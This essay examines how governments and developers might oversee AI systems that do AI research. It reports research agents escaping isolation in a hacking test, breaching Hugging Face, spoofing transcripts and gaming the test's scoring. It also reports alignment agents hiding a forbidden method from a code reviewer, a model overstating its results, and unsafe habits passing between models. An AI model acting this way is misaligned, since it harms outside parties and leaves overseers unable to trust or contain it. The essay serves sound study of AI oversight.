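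Both Astra cases involve one company, OpenAI, acting under its own policy. They show that a developer can restrict or cancel a release for the sake of users and still continue its research. OpenAI has not published a record of either model's role in that research, so the cases provide little evidence about it.

### What the law covers before release

The main laws on frontier AI address internal use, but they require much less information about it than about a release. Kwon and Casper compared these laws in January 2026. California had passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December and takes effect in January 2027, so some details may differ from the version Kwon and Casper analysed.

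SB 53 and the RAISE Act treat internal use almost identically. Both require a developer to publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model, and both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company needs no report. The largest developers must still publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review their assessments before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

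| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular report on internal use | Confidential summary of catastrophic risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter to an office of the Department of Financial Services | High-level safety framework to the EU's AI Office, with no quarterly report |
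| Incident report | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Serious incidents at any stage of a model's life |
| Detailed report on a model | Public, before release | Public, before release | To the AI Office when the developer places the model on the market |

Neither state defines "extensively". A developer could judge this by the number of staff who use a model, the hours the model works or how much the company relies on it. A model may also go from an experiment to an everyday tool without any single decision that would legally count as the start of extensive use. Developers decide for themselves which changes to a model are large enough to require a new disclosure, so a series of small changes might never lead to one.

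Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for checking the summaries in the quarterly reports against what happens inside the company. New York requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model there, and to renew the registration every two years. The state will then know which companies to ask, though not which models they use internally. California has no register, but unlike New York, it protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report concerns.

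The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which seems to include internal deployment in the EU. But for general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra, the relevant article mentions only placing a model on the market. To close this gap, Kwon and Casper rely on a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act. It says that a developer that builds its model into a system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. On this reading, the Act would cover most internal use in the EU.

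Systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research are exempt. Kwon and Casper think this exemption should not cover AI that speeds up the development of commercial models, but nobody has tested this interpretation. They also say that for purely internal models, regulators mainly see the developer's high-level framework, because the detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market. That is hard to reconcile with the recital, since if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due as well.

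A US federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, depends much more on release. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but its ban on deploying a non-compliant model applies only once the model leaves the developer's custody. The department would also need to know an internal model existed before it could ask for the model.

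None of these laws specifically requires developers to report how much of their AI research is done by AI systems. By Anthropic's count, Claude came to lead a quarter of the company's research over six months. A regulator receiving quarterly reports would have had about two in that time, and both could have left out the increase, because they only have to summarise assessments of catastrophic risk. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that mandatory reporting either covers internal AI research inadequately or doesn't specify which indicators developers must report.

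### Release as the main checkpoint

Lawmakers have good reasons to concentrate on release. A release has a date, so a regulator can easily check whether the developer published the required report beforehand. After the release, customers, journalists, competitors and independent researchers can examine the model and find faults that the developer missed or concealed. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that companies often make meaningful improvements once a problem becomes public.

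Release is also when many of the risks to the public begin. A fraudster can't misuse a model without access to it, and a faulty model can't give a patient bad advice if no patient or doctor uses it. The regulator also has a strong sanction, because a developer loses revenue from a model it can't sell. Checking at release leaves researchers free to train many models that never work well enough to sell. It also protects safety research, in which researchers sometimes deliberately make a model misbehave to study how that happens. A rule that treated each of these experiments as a deployment could burden much harmless work, as Kwon and Casper recognise.

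These arguments are convincing for misuse by customers but much weaker for harm that occurs before release, such as the Hugging Face attack. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators in other industries step in before a product is on the market. US nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit their trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing starts. A drug trial exposes people to risk from its first day, which an ordinary training run doesn't, so the comparison fits best when an internal model can reach outside systems or do research on its successor.

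A regulator who wanted to intervene earlier would have little information. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting by frontier developers on how much of their research is automated, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in new models comes from AI's ideas. They also warn that internal research agents have access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised such an agent could subtly influence later models, and tests at release might not detect the change.

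CSET also found the outside evidence patchy, and warns that research could accelerate in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems operate outside the company. Faster research would also mean that developers build more generations of models before a given model reaches a checkpoint at release. Suppose staff get each model four months before the public does. If each round of research takes six months to produce a new model, the public is never more than one generation behind. If a round takes one month, the public is four generations behind, and the model that regulators are examining has already helped to produce several successors. Two more months of testing before release would make each released model safer for users, but would put the public six generations behind unless the developer also delayed its own use of the model.

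## Can deployed systems be kept safe apart from the research loop?

A regulator several generations behind the newest model could still protect the public if every system people used were safe in itself. Developers could then do research at any speed, while society managed the products case by case. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that this could work.

### Drexler's case for separation

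K. Eric Drexler treats AI research as a collection of tasks, such as designing architectures, tuning training settings and testing components. AI takes over more and more of these tasks, and each advance helps automate the next. Progress could become very fast this way without any program rewriting itself.

Drexler calls the products of this research services, meaning systems that each do a bounded task with bounded resources. One of his main examples is a superb translation system, which might need to know a great deal of chemistry, history and philosophy but finishes its job when it has translated the text. It needs no machinery for building AI, and because it stays the same after training, its developer can test it at length before anybody relies on it. Drexler argues that strong optimisation would keep it on task, since effort spent on anything else would make it a less efficient translator.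 Enough services of this kind, including the service of developing new ones, could together do whatever people might want from a superintelligent agent.

Drexler argues that research on algorithms and training methods produces components, which affect the world only after someone builds them into applications. Applications need careful management, but they "stand outside the inner loop of basic-technology improvement". He points out that the question of whether human oversight would slow progress is about basic research, while worries about risk are typically about applications. A developer could therefore do basic research quickly and still be careful with applications.

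Drexler also thinks that people can stay involved in fast research. They cause delays when they participate in individual steps, because those steps have to wait for them. But they can work alongside the research without holding it up, either guiding it by setting goals and assessing results, or monitoring it by watching where information and computing power go and what new components can do. A developer could therefore take people out of the individual steps to gain speed and still keep the oversight that safety depends on.

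Drexler's later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* applies the same view to present-day AI. Improvement comes from many tools and teams at once, through better code generation, experiment tracking and searches for good training settings. Removing one bottleneck brings only a modest gain, though removing all of them "would mean a revolution". Because the process is gradual and people mediate it, they should have many opportunities to inspect it.

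Drexler's description of the research loop has held up well. The faster kernels, automated experiments and AI-written code of 2026 look much more like his account than like Yudkowsky's seed AI. But his safety claim is weaker than it first appears. He says that research loops "need not" affect the world directly, which means only that a developer could run them that way, and he leaves open what monitoring would be needed. He also doesn't claim that services are harmless, since criminals could use them and developers could use them to build dangerous agents.

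### Bounded services and general agents

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, written after several conversations with Drexler, Ngo (2019) objected that the plan faces a dilemma, because a very powerful service is hard to make safe, but weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single general agent.

Many tasks are hard to divide among separate services. Ngo's example was the essay he was writing. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise that impression as he wrote, and he couldn't see how one service could form it and another do the writing. He also noted that systems trained on a whole task were already outperforming systems that people had divided into parts by hand. If many services need the same abilities, it is cheaper to build one system that has them all.

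On the form that products would take, Ngo has been closer to the truth. Anthropic sells Claude for many kinds of work and also has Claude do much of its research. A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* made a similar point about ChatGPT, which is more unified than Drexler's report would have led readers to expect. (CAIS stands for comprehensive AI services.)

Drexler's update on language models, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, still describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services, and the later essay says that it doesn't matter how general any single tool is. This is a fair defence of bounded *use*. A company can put a general model inside a translation service that has no other tools and no memory of earlier texts. But the same model can also be used in the research loop with far more freedom, so a fault in the model is present in both research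 and application, even if they are separate activities.

Ngo's other main argument is that a company facing competition has little reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI system's strategic advice. Narrow systems could then merge into one that runs the company with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

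In the report, Drexler accepts that competition will push people to hand over fast tactical decisions to AI systems, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading. He thinks strategic decisions are different because the stakes are higher and there is more time. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and he expects senior people to want to keep the authority to choose among them.

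That seems plausible for a company's five-year plan. It is less convincing for AI research, where the important decisions include which of a hundred experiments to run this week. Drexler says a decision maker in a hurry could scan a menu of options and choose by instinct. But if the person can't tell a good option from a bad one, the choice adds little safety.

Ngo also expects general agents to overtake bounded services eventually, because the agents would have a more efficient structure and would work harder at improving themselves. Drexler replies that by then the world could have superintelligent security services to contain them. This requires the security services to arrive before the dangerous agents, and neither the report nor Ngo's comments establish which would come first.

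### A six-week review

Suppose a developer or regulator takes six weeks to review a system before anyone may use it. If AI progresses ten times as fast as it does now, as software does at the end of Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, AI will advance as much during the review as it now does in 60 weeks. That is slightly longer than the 13 months between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Pace of AI progress compared with today | Progress during a six-week review, at today's pace | Review time that would keep the gap at six weeks |
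|---|---|---|
| Same | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Twice | 12 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 5 times | 30 weeks | 8 days |
| 10 times | 60 weeks | 4 days |

(If software alone speeds up tenfold and developers get no more chips, the row for 5 times applies, on Forethought's assumption that half of progress comes from compute.)

Drexler's argument is strongest when the deployed system never changes, because a long review of it stays accurate even as research moves on. Reviewers' findings about the mistakes of a fixed translation system, for example, are as true in week 60 as in week 6, and a hospital can go on using the system for years.

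Findings about how well a system withstands its surroundings go out of date much faster. Reviewers may establish that a banking system resists attacks by present-day models, but by the end of the review criminals could have models a year more advanced. The tests may also be out of date, because the reviewers designed them around the abilities of earlier models. And the faster research moves, the more progress users miss while they wait for a review. Today a hospital that waits misses six weeks of progress, but if research moved ten times faster, it would miss more than a year's worth at today's pace, so the pressure to skip the review would grow.

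The workload would grow too. If each review takes six weeks, a developer that releases two major models a year needs 12 weeks of review. With 20 models a year it needs 120 weeks, so two or three reviews would always be under way. More staff or AI testers could handle that, but they couldn't shorten a trial that has to follow users for a month to see whether those users come to trust the system too much.

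### Faults that pass from model to model

A model that works on its successor may write code, produce training examples and grade answers. An error in any of these can end up in the next model or mislead the people who design it. An agent that overstates what it has achieved, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did in OpenAI's tests, could persuade researchers to adopt a method that doesn't work.

Developers can filter wrong answers out of training data, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model can inherit traits from another model in a way that such filters miss. They named this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.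 They then fine-tune a "student" (an already trained model) on the remaining lists, which means training it further. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked about its favourite animal, it sometimes gives answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but only for some animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. It also appeared when the teacher produced code or written reasoning instead of numbers. The teacher and student had to start from the same base model or from models that behaved alike. Nief and colleagues think the student reproduces the teacher's slightly unusual choice of digits by picking up the bias that causes it.

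A model can pass on dangerous habits in the same way as a harmless preference, such as a love of cats. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested this with a teacher agent that tended to delete files and close accounts when it could have archived or flagged them. The teacher carried out safe tasks that gave it no reason to delete anything, and keyword filters then cleaned the records of its work. A student trained on these records still learned to prefer deleting. The effect was largest when the student had a moderate number of actions to choose from.

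*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested ordinary language, with a teacher that paraphrased texts faithfully. Two of five traits passed strongly to the student, two weakly and one not at all. The study used only GPT-4.1 nano and tested no traits that matter for safety.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. Most open-model experiments use LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's size depends on a number called the rank. With a teacher that had a preference for wolves, the student's answers mentioned wolves 1 per cent of the time at rank 2, 50 per cent at rank 32 and 22 per cent at rank 256, compared with 9 per cent before training. The transfer disappeared when they trained the whole model instead of an add-on. It also nearly disappeared when they removed the standard opening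 instruction that the student had seen in training, with the rate at rank 32 falling from 50 to 13 per cent. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the results for its models also depend on LoRA.

Transfer between different model families seems harder. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals in both directions between Qwen and OLMo, another open model, and concluded that none transferred. However, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study in which a trait did transfer between architectures through ordinary language. That study suggests that numbers are a poor carrier.

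Vo and colleagues also tested whether a trait would pass down a chain of models. They trained a model to prefer owls, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on filtered numbers that the first model had produced. That copy produced the numbers for the next, and so on for ten generations. The first model mentioned owls every time it was asked to choose an animal. The rate fell to 56 per cent in the first generation and 21 per cent in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first generation, the rate fell by only about a tenth with each new one. Ten generations would take five years at six months each but only ten months at one month each, so a faster loop could carry a fault through many models before anyone noticed it.

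Their second finding is more troubling for testers, who would have concluded that the trait was gone if they had looked only at answers given without the standard opening instruction. Without that instruction, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the teacher's direction on every question. The researchers also measured how far a tenth-generation model had shifted with the instruction in place. When they added that shift to an untouched copy of the original model, the copy began to mention owls even without the instruction.

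These rates describe three chains, two of which Vo and colleagues chose because most of their teachers' answers passed the filter. In another chain, the teacher wrote mostly text instead of numbers, so few of its answers passed the filter and the trait died out. All the chains used LoRA and restarted from the same base model each time. On present evidence, a real successor with a new base model and full training is much less likely to inherit traits this way. The risk is greater when a developer builds several versions from one base model, as OpenAI may have done with the later versions of Astra.

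A defence may also be possible. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reproduced the effect in eight new kinds of training task and reports a method that detects and prevents the transfer without making the student worse at the task. This study also used LoRA, so it adds evidence that the effect is common with LoRA but doesn't resolve the doubts about full training.

### What research agents can reach

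A translation service needs only the text it is translating, but an agent that improves training code has to read the code, change it and run experiments. RAND found that such agents can have access to a developer's most sensitive code, data and models. The research loop therefore gives the most freedom to systems that the developer may not have finished testing.

Drexler's monitoring would cover some of this, since it includes watching information flows. A developer could also give each agent only the access that its task requires. But when an agent needs more, somebody has to decide whether to allow it, which delays the work. If each of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform made one request a day and a person spent two minutes on each request, the reviews would take 1,000 hours a day, or eight hours each for 125 people. Developers will want to grant broad permissions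 in advance or let another model decide, and in both cases people know less about what the agents can access.

An AI system can harm outsiders before it is released. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills with some of the usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

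Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days. noze's summary of the findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. They also found that 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so the agents' records were not fully reliable evidence.

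Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, says that within four hours the agents had worked out a general way to cheat on the test, and that they then spent days trying to get the cheating accepted. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and feared that it could be the last.

A defender of separation could fairly blame the incident on poor isolation. The agents were taking a hacking test, not looking for better architectures, and OpenAI had deliberately weakened their safeguards. With stronger isolation, the test might have harmed nobody. But developers need to test dangerous abilities in every round of the loop, and more capable models require stronger isolation. The incident shows that a system can affect outsiders before anybody turns it into a product, but not that research can never be contained.

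### Judging research that people no longer do

Under Drexler's plan, people can stop doing research but still guide and monitor it. Researchers learn to recognise a suspicious result largely by running experiments and finding out why some fail. Drexler doesn't discuss the problem in these terms, but if AI does that work for ten years, the people who are supposed to assess it may never have learned to recognise such a result.

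Nobody seems to have measured this loss of skill in AI research. The falling attendance at OpenAI's office hours for broken experiments could be an early sign, because researchers who bring fewer faults to their colleagues may get less practice at diagnosing them. The decline could equally mean that models now save researchers from tedious work and give them more time to think about results.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a better-developed argument about research that even experts find hard to judge. It describes a chain of AI agents in which each one helps people align the next. Even if no agent tries to sabotage the work, the paper argues, the results could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. The developer would then put the next agent to work, wrongly believing it was safe. The danger is greatest in what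 the paper calls fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard for a correct answer.

If an agent reports that a model has no hidden goals, no measurement can settle whether that is true, and the evidence may be a long argument about the model's internal workings. A second agent can check the argument, but it may miss the same errors as the first, especially if both are built on the same base model. A person who has never done such research can judge little beyond how well the report is written.

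This would also weaken the management of finished systems. Regulators and developers need experts to design tests for medical or banking applications, and many of those experts would have learned how models fail by building them.

### Safety research can speed up too

The AI systems that speed up the research loop can also look for ways to make models safer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a large experiment of this kind by researchers at Anthropic and Berkeley. The experiment covered ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), power seeking and the disclosure of private information.

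For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then tested the resulting model on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents shared their findings and continued for up to 48 hours.

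A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that it closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. This made it hard for agents to succeed by training a model for one particular test.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. In each case, the top method also improved on the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the new models did better on almost every fault.

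Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to come up with a method for one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't see results and revise their ideas, while the agents could pick the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. In a fairer test of human guidance, 30 runs started from a researcher's idea and 30 others from the agents' own choice. The two groups did about equally well.

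In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had raised Opus's score to 65 per cent using around 2,400 training examples. The released version, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. A fast research loop would need this arrangement, in which an existing model helps make its more capable successor safe.

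All of this depends on having a good measure of the fault. The agents had no target to optimise without benchmarks, and when they had only one, their methods didn't generalise. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare faults may have no benchmark at all. They didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks.

Some faults may take much longer to observe than those in the study. Five agents working in parallel can complete 150 half-hour training runs in 15 hours. If a fault appears only after an agent has worked for three days, the same number of attempts takes 90 days. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability. The gap between them could then widen even as safety research gets faster.

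The agents also cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance, but some tried to hide a forbidden method from the model that reviewed their code. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating. That is reassuring about these agents, but they weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the agents behind the Hugging Face attack put far more effort into beating a test.

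The agents in the study produced more methods than people could check by rerunning them, so each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before it saw any results. These papers preserve some human understanding, because a reader can learn what an agent tried and why. But the methods grew more complex during every run. Human ideas also brought no measurable benefit, so a developer under pressure would have little reason to keep asking for them.

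Two outside factors also help separation. Rapid gains may stay narrow, improving algorithms much more than the systems that doctors or banks use. Most organisations also adopt new systems slowly. If a hospital waits a year before introducing a model, other users will have found many of its faults by then. Neither factor helps against criminals, who can adopt a model on the day it is released, or against a model that causes harm within the developer's own organisation.

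### When separation holds

Whether deployment control can do its job without control of research depends on three conditions that can change separately.

| Condition | Separation holds | Separation weakens | Separation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Reviewers finish with one model before its successor starts work | The successor is at work before the review ends | Several generations build on a fault before anyone finds it |
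| Human involvement | People do enough of the research to recognise a bad result | People choose among AI proposals and check a sample | People approve results that they can't assess |
| Quality of testing | Tests cover internal models and find hidden faults before those models get broad access | Tests find only known faults that are easy to measure | Models can evade or manipulate the tests |

The limit on how fast research can go before reviews fall behind may not be far above today's pace. If a full round of research takes six months now and gets shorter in proportion to progress, a six-week review takes longer than a round once progress is a little more than four times as fast. If a round takes three months now, that happens at just over twice today's pace. A minimum length for each round would help only if it were longer than the review. Faster testing would raise the limit for faults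 that testers can measure quickly, but not for those that take weeks to appear.

Human involvement in 2026 fits the middle column. People still set the priorities, but Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research and does large parts of most of the rest. Testing for ordinary faults is also somewhere in the middle, but testing of the most capable agents has already failed at least once.

The conditions matter less for a narrow product that doesn't change. A developer can thoroughly test a translation service that has no other tools, and can switch it off if it goes wrong, almost regardless of how fast research is moving. The conditions matter most for general models that also work on their successors, because an undetected fault in one of them can affect the research, the next model and the tests the next model has to pass.

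Good testing could partly offset the risks of faster research. If developers could reliably find faults in a new model within a day and contain it until they had, Drexler's fast research loop might be safe at ten times today's pace. Slower research can't make up for poor containment in the same way, because the Hugging Face attack happened at today's pace, with people still in charge of the research.

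## Controls inside the research loop

Slowing the research loop while customers keep using finished models requires controls inside the developer. These could limit the chips available for experiments or for running AI researchers, require approval before a training run starts or before a new model does research, or cap how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Developers now make nearly all these decisions. A government could make some of them, but it would need to see much more of the research than it does today.

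### Limiting the chips

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments increase oversight of data centres used for automated AI research, and work with operators and AI companies on ways to pause particular research workloads. An operator can cut off chips immediately, but it may not know what they are being used for, because the same chips can run an experiment in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon. It would need the developer's records of what each job was for, and a developer could mislabel an experiment.

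Whether it is better to limit experiments or AI researchers depends on $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between them. Suppose automation has multiplied research labour by 100 while experimental compute has stayed the same. The table uses the earlier formula with equal weights to show how much research effort falls if a regulator then halves either labour or compute.

| Limit | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
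|---|---|---|---|
| Half the experimental compute | 50% | 29% | 5% |
| Half the AI research labour | 1% | 29% | 46% |

A limit on experiments works very well if $\sigma$ is 0.5, but self-sustaining acceleration is unlikely in that case anyway. Acceleration is much more likely if $\sigma$ is 2, and the same limit then does almost nothing because AI researchers can make up for the missing experiments. A regulator who doesn't know $\sigma$ would have to limit both experiments and AI researchers.

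A limit on the chips that run AI researchers would also weaken as inference became more efficient. The regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, but only the developer knows how fast efficiency is rising.

Safeguards can use research compute too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of compute. If that applied to all the company's research, it would offset about eight weeks of growth at the recent pace of 3.3-fold a year.

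### Approving a training run

A frontier training run occupies many chips for months, so it is easier to notice than a change in what researchers are working on. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, as used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

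Before a training run starts, the developer has to make a safety case for a model that doesn't exist yet. Reviewing the case during the run helps, because testers can examine the partly trained model. But if the case fails partway through, the developer already has a model it could use for research. The reviewer therefore needs authority over what happens to that model as well as over the rest of the run.

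### Letting a new model do research

By November 2026, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model moved from research to practical use by employees, and another before release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal advisory group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The first review comes before internal use, where the law is weakest. However, the research stage before that review includes using models in sandboxes (closed computing environments) as well as training and testing them, so a model might be able to help develop its successor before passing the review.

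Amodei proposes a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build a more capable one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he combines this speed limit on recursive self-improvement with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and a rule tying capabilities to safety. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing the limit to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction from running away. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

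The wait sets a minimum length for each round, and the difference between 14 and 90 days matters a great deal once rounds get short. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that each round doubles efficiency and that everything except the wait takes no time.

| Wait | Most rounds in a year | Efficiency after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 67 million times |
| 60 days | 6 | 64 times |
| 90 days | 4 | 16 times |

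Experiments and training would lower all these figures. In a six-month round, a 14-day wait adds about 8 per cent to its length, while a wait of 60 to 90 days adds a third to a half. Anthropic's trial may show whether such a rule is workable, but it would hardly slow research now and would allow extremely fast growth later.

A waiting period could fail in several ways. The previous model can still do research during the wait. A developer could also keep training one model in small weekly steps and claim that no step produced a new model. Or it could aim for a larger gain in each round. To enforce the rule, someone would have to read logs showing which models do what work.

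### Limiting the gain

Chan and colleagues also mention limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a similar approach without a timetable. Developers would agree on capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

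OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). If a model gives a passage of $N$ tokens the probability $P$, its perplexity is $P^{-1/N}$. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Developers can track perplexity throughout the main training run, long before the model is ready for tests of practical work.

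But the scores are hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models each give the same passage a probability of $2^{-1200}$, but one developer splits it into 400 tokens and the other into 300. The first model has a perplexity of 8 and the second 16, although they predict the text equally well. Developers could correct for this by counting characters instead of tokens and agreeing on a test text.

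Other weaknesses are harder to fix. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer could therefore stay below a threshold and still make its models much better at research through post-training. OpenAI published its own scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. It also left open who would enforce the limits.

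### What developers would have to report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, many of which track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap by producing more code and experiments than people can check, or narrow it by giving researchers more time and better tools for checking.

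Several metrics indicate how much a developer relies on AI, including the number of human researchers, compute as a share of research spending, how compute is divided among activities, and a list of what AI systems may do without human approval. These are fairly easy to collect, but they don't show whether the research is under control.

To estimate the risk of skipping review, a developer could go back over code and analyses that AI produced and count the defects at each level of review. For example, it might find serious defects in 5 per cent of unchecked work and 1 per cent of checked work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* describes this as one of the hardest metrics to collect.

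A developer can also tell an AI system to sabotage an experiment in a copy of the research environment, then count how often the monitors notice. This tests the monitors, but not whether a model would attempt sabotage without being told to. Counts of real incidents provide evidence about that, but they are easy to misread. A company with poor monitoring will report few incidents, and one that improves its monitoring may report more even if its models behave better.

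Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments set up a confidential system for companies to report incidents, their use of AI in high-stakes research decisions, how they divide their compute, and what share of their spending goes to compute. Companies might accept this more readily if the government published only industry totals. But those totals could hide that one company's research had begun to accelerate, which is probably what a regulator most needs to know.

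Cunningham and colleagues ask for data that would help calculate whether the loop can sustain itself. Their three biggest unknowns are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside companies, how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and inference, and how much AI contributes to research.

Total spending would also help if a company published an index of its input prices. If spending tripled in a year while the average price of staff and compute fell by a third, research effort would have grown 4.5-fold. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled over that year, $r$ would be 0.73, but ignoring the price change would give 1.

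AI's contribution is harder to report. Cunningham and colleagues suggest reporting the share of technical advances that AI produces, but if a model proposes a method, a person picks it from a list and another model tests it, the company has to decide who gets the credit. They would also like a randomised trial that measures how much more researchers achieve with a more capable model.

Somebody must then decide which results are bad enough to require action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed values of its published metrics that would trigger limits. The 15 per cent condition from the earlier calibration is a possible starting point. For example, a developer could agree to slow down when its best estimate of the loop's strength reached 0.8. But estimates from present data range from about 0.1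 to more than 1, so the developer could easily choose assumptions that kept the estimate below 0.8.

### Thresholds in company policies

The companies' safety policies include thresholds for AI research, but these mostly describe abilities in words. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "High" level for self-improvement if it helped as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. "Critical" meant fully automated AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. High required stronger security, and Critical required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

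Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. A model reaches the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. At these levels, the framework calls for stronger protection of the model's weights and a safety review before large-scale internal use.

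Anthropic used to set its lower threshold at a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher, and its higher one at a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is more realistic about competition, but it rules out a pause in a close race, when a company is most tempted to take risks.

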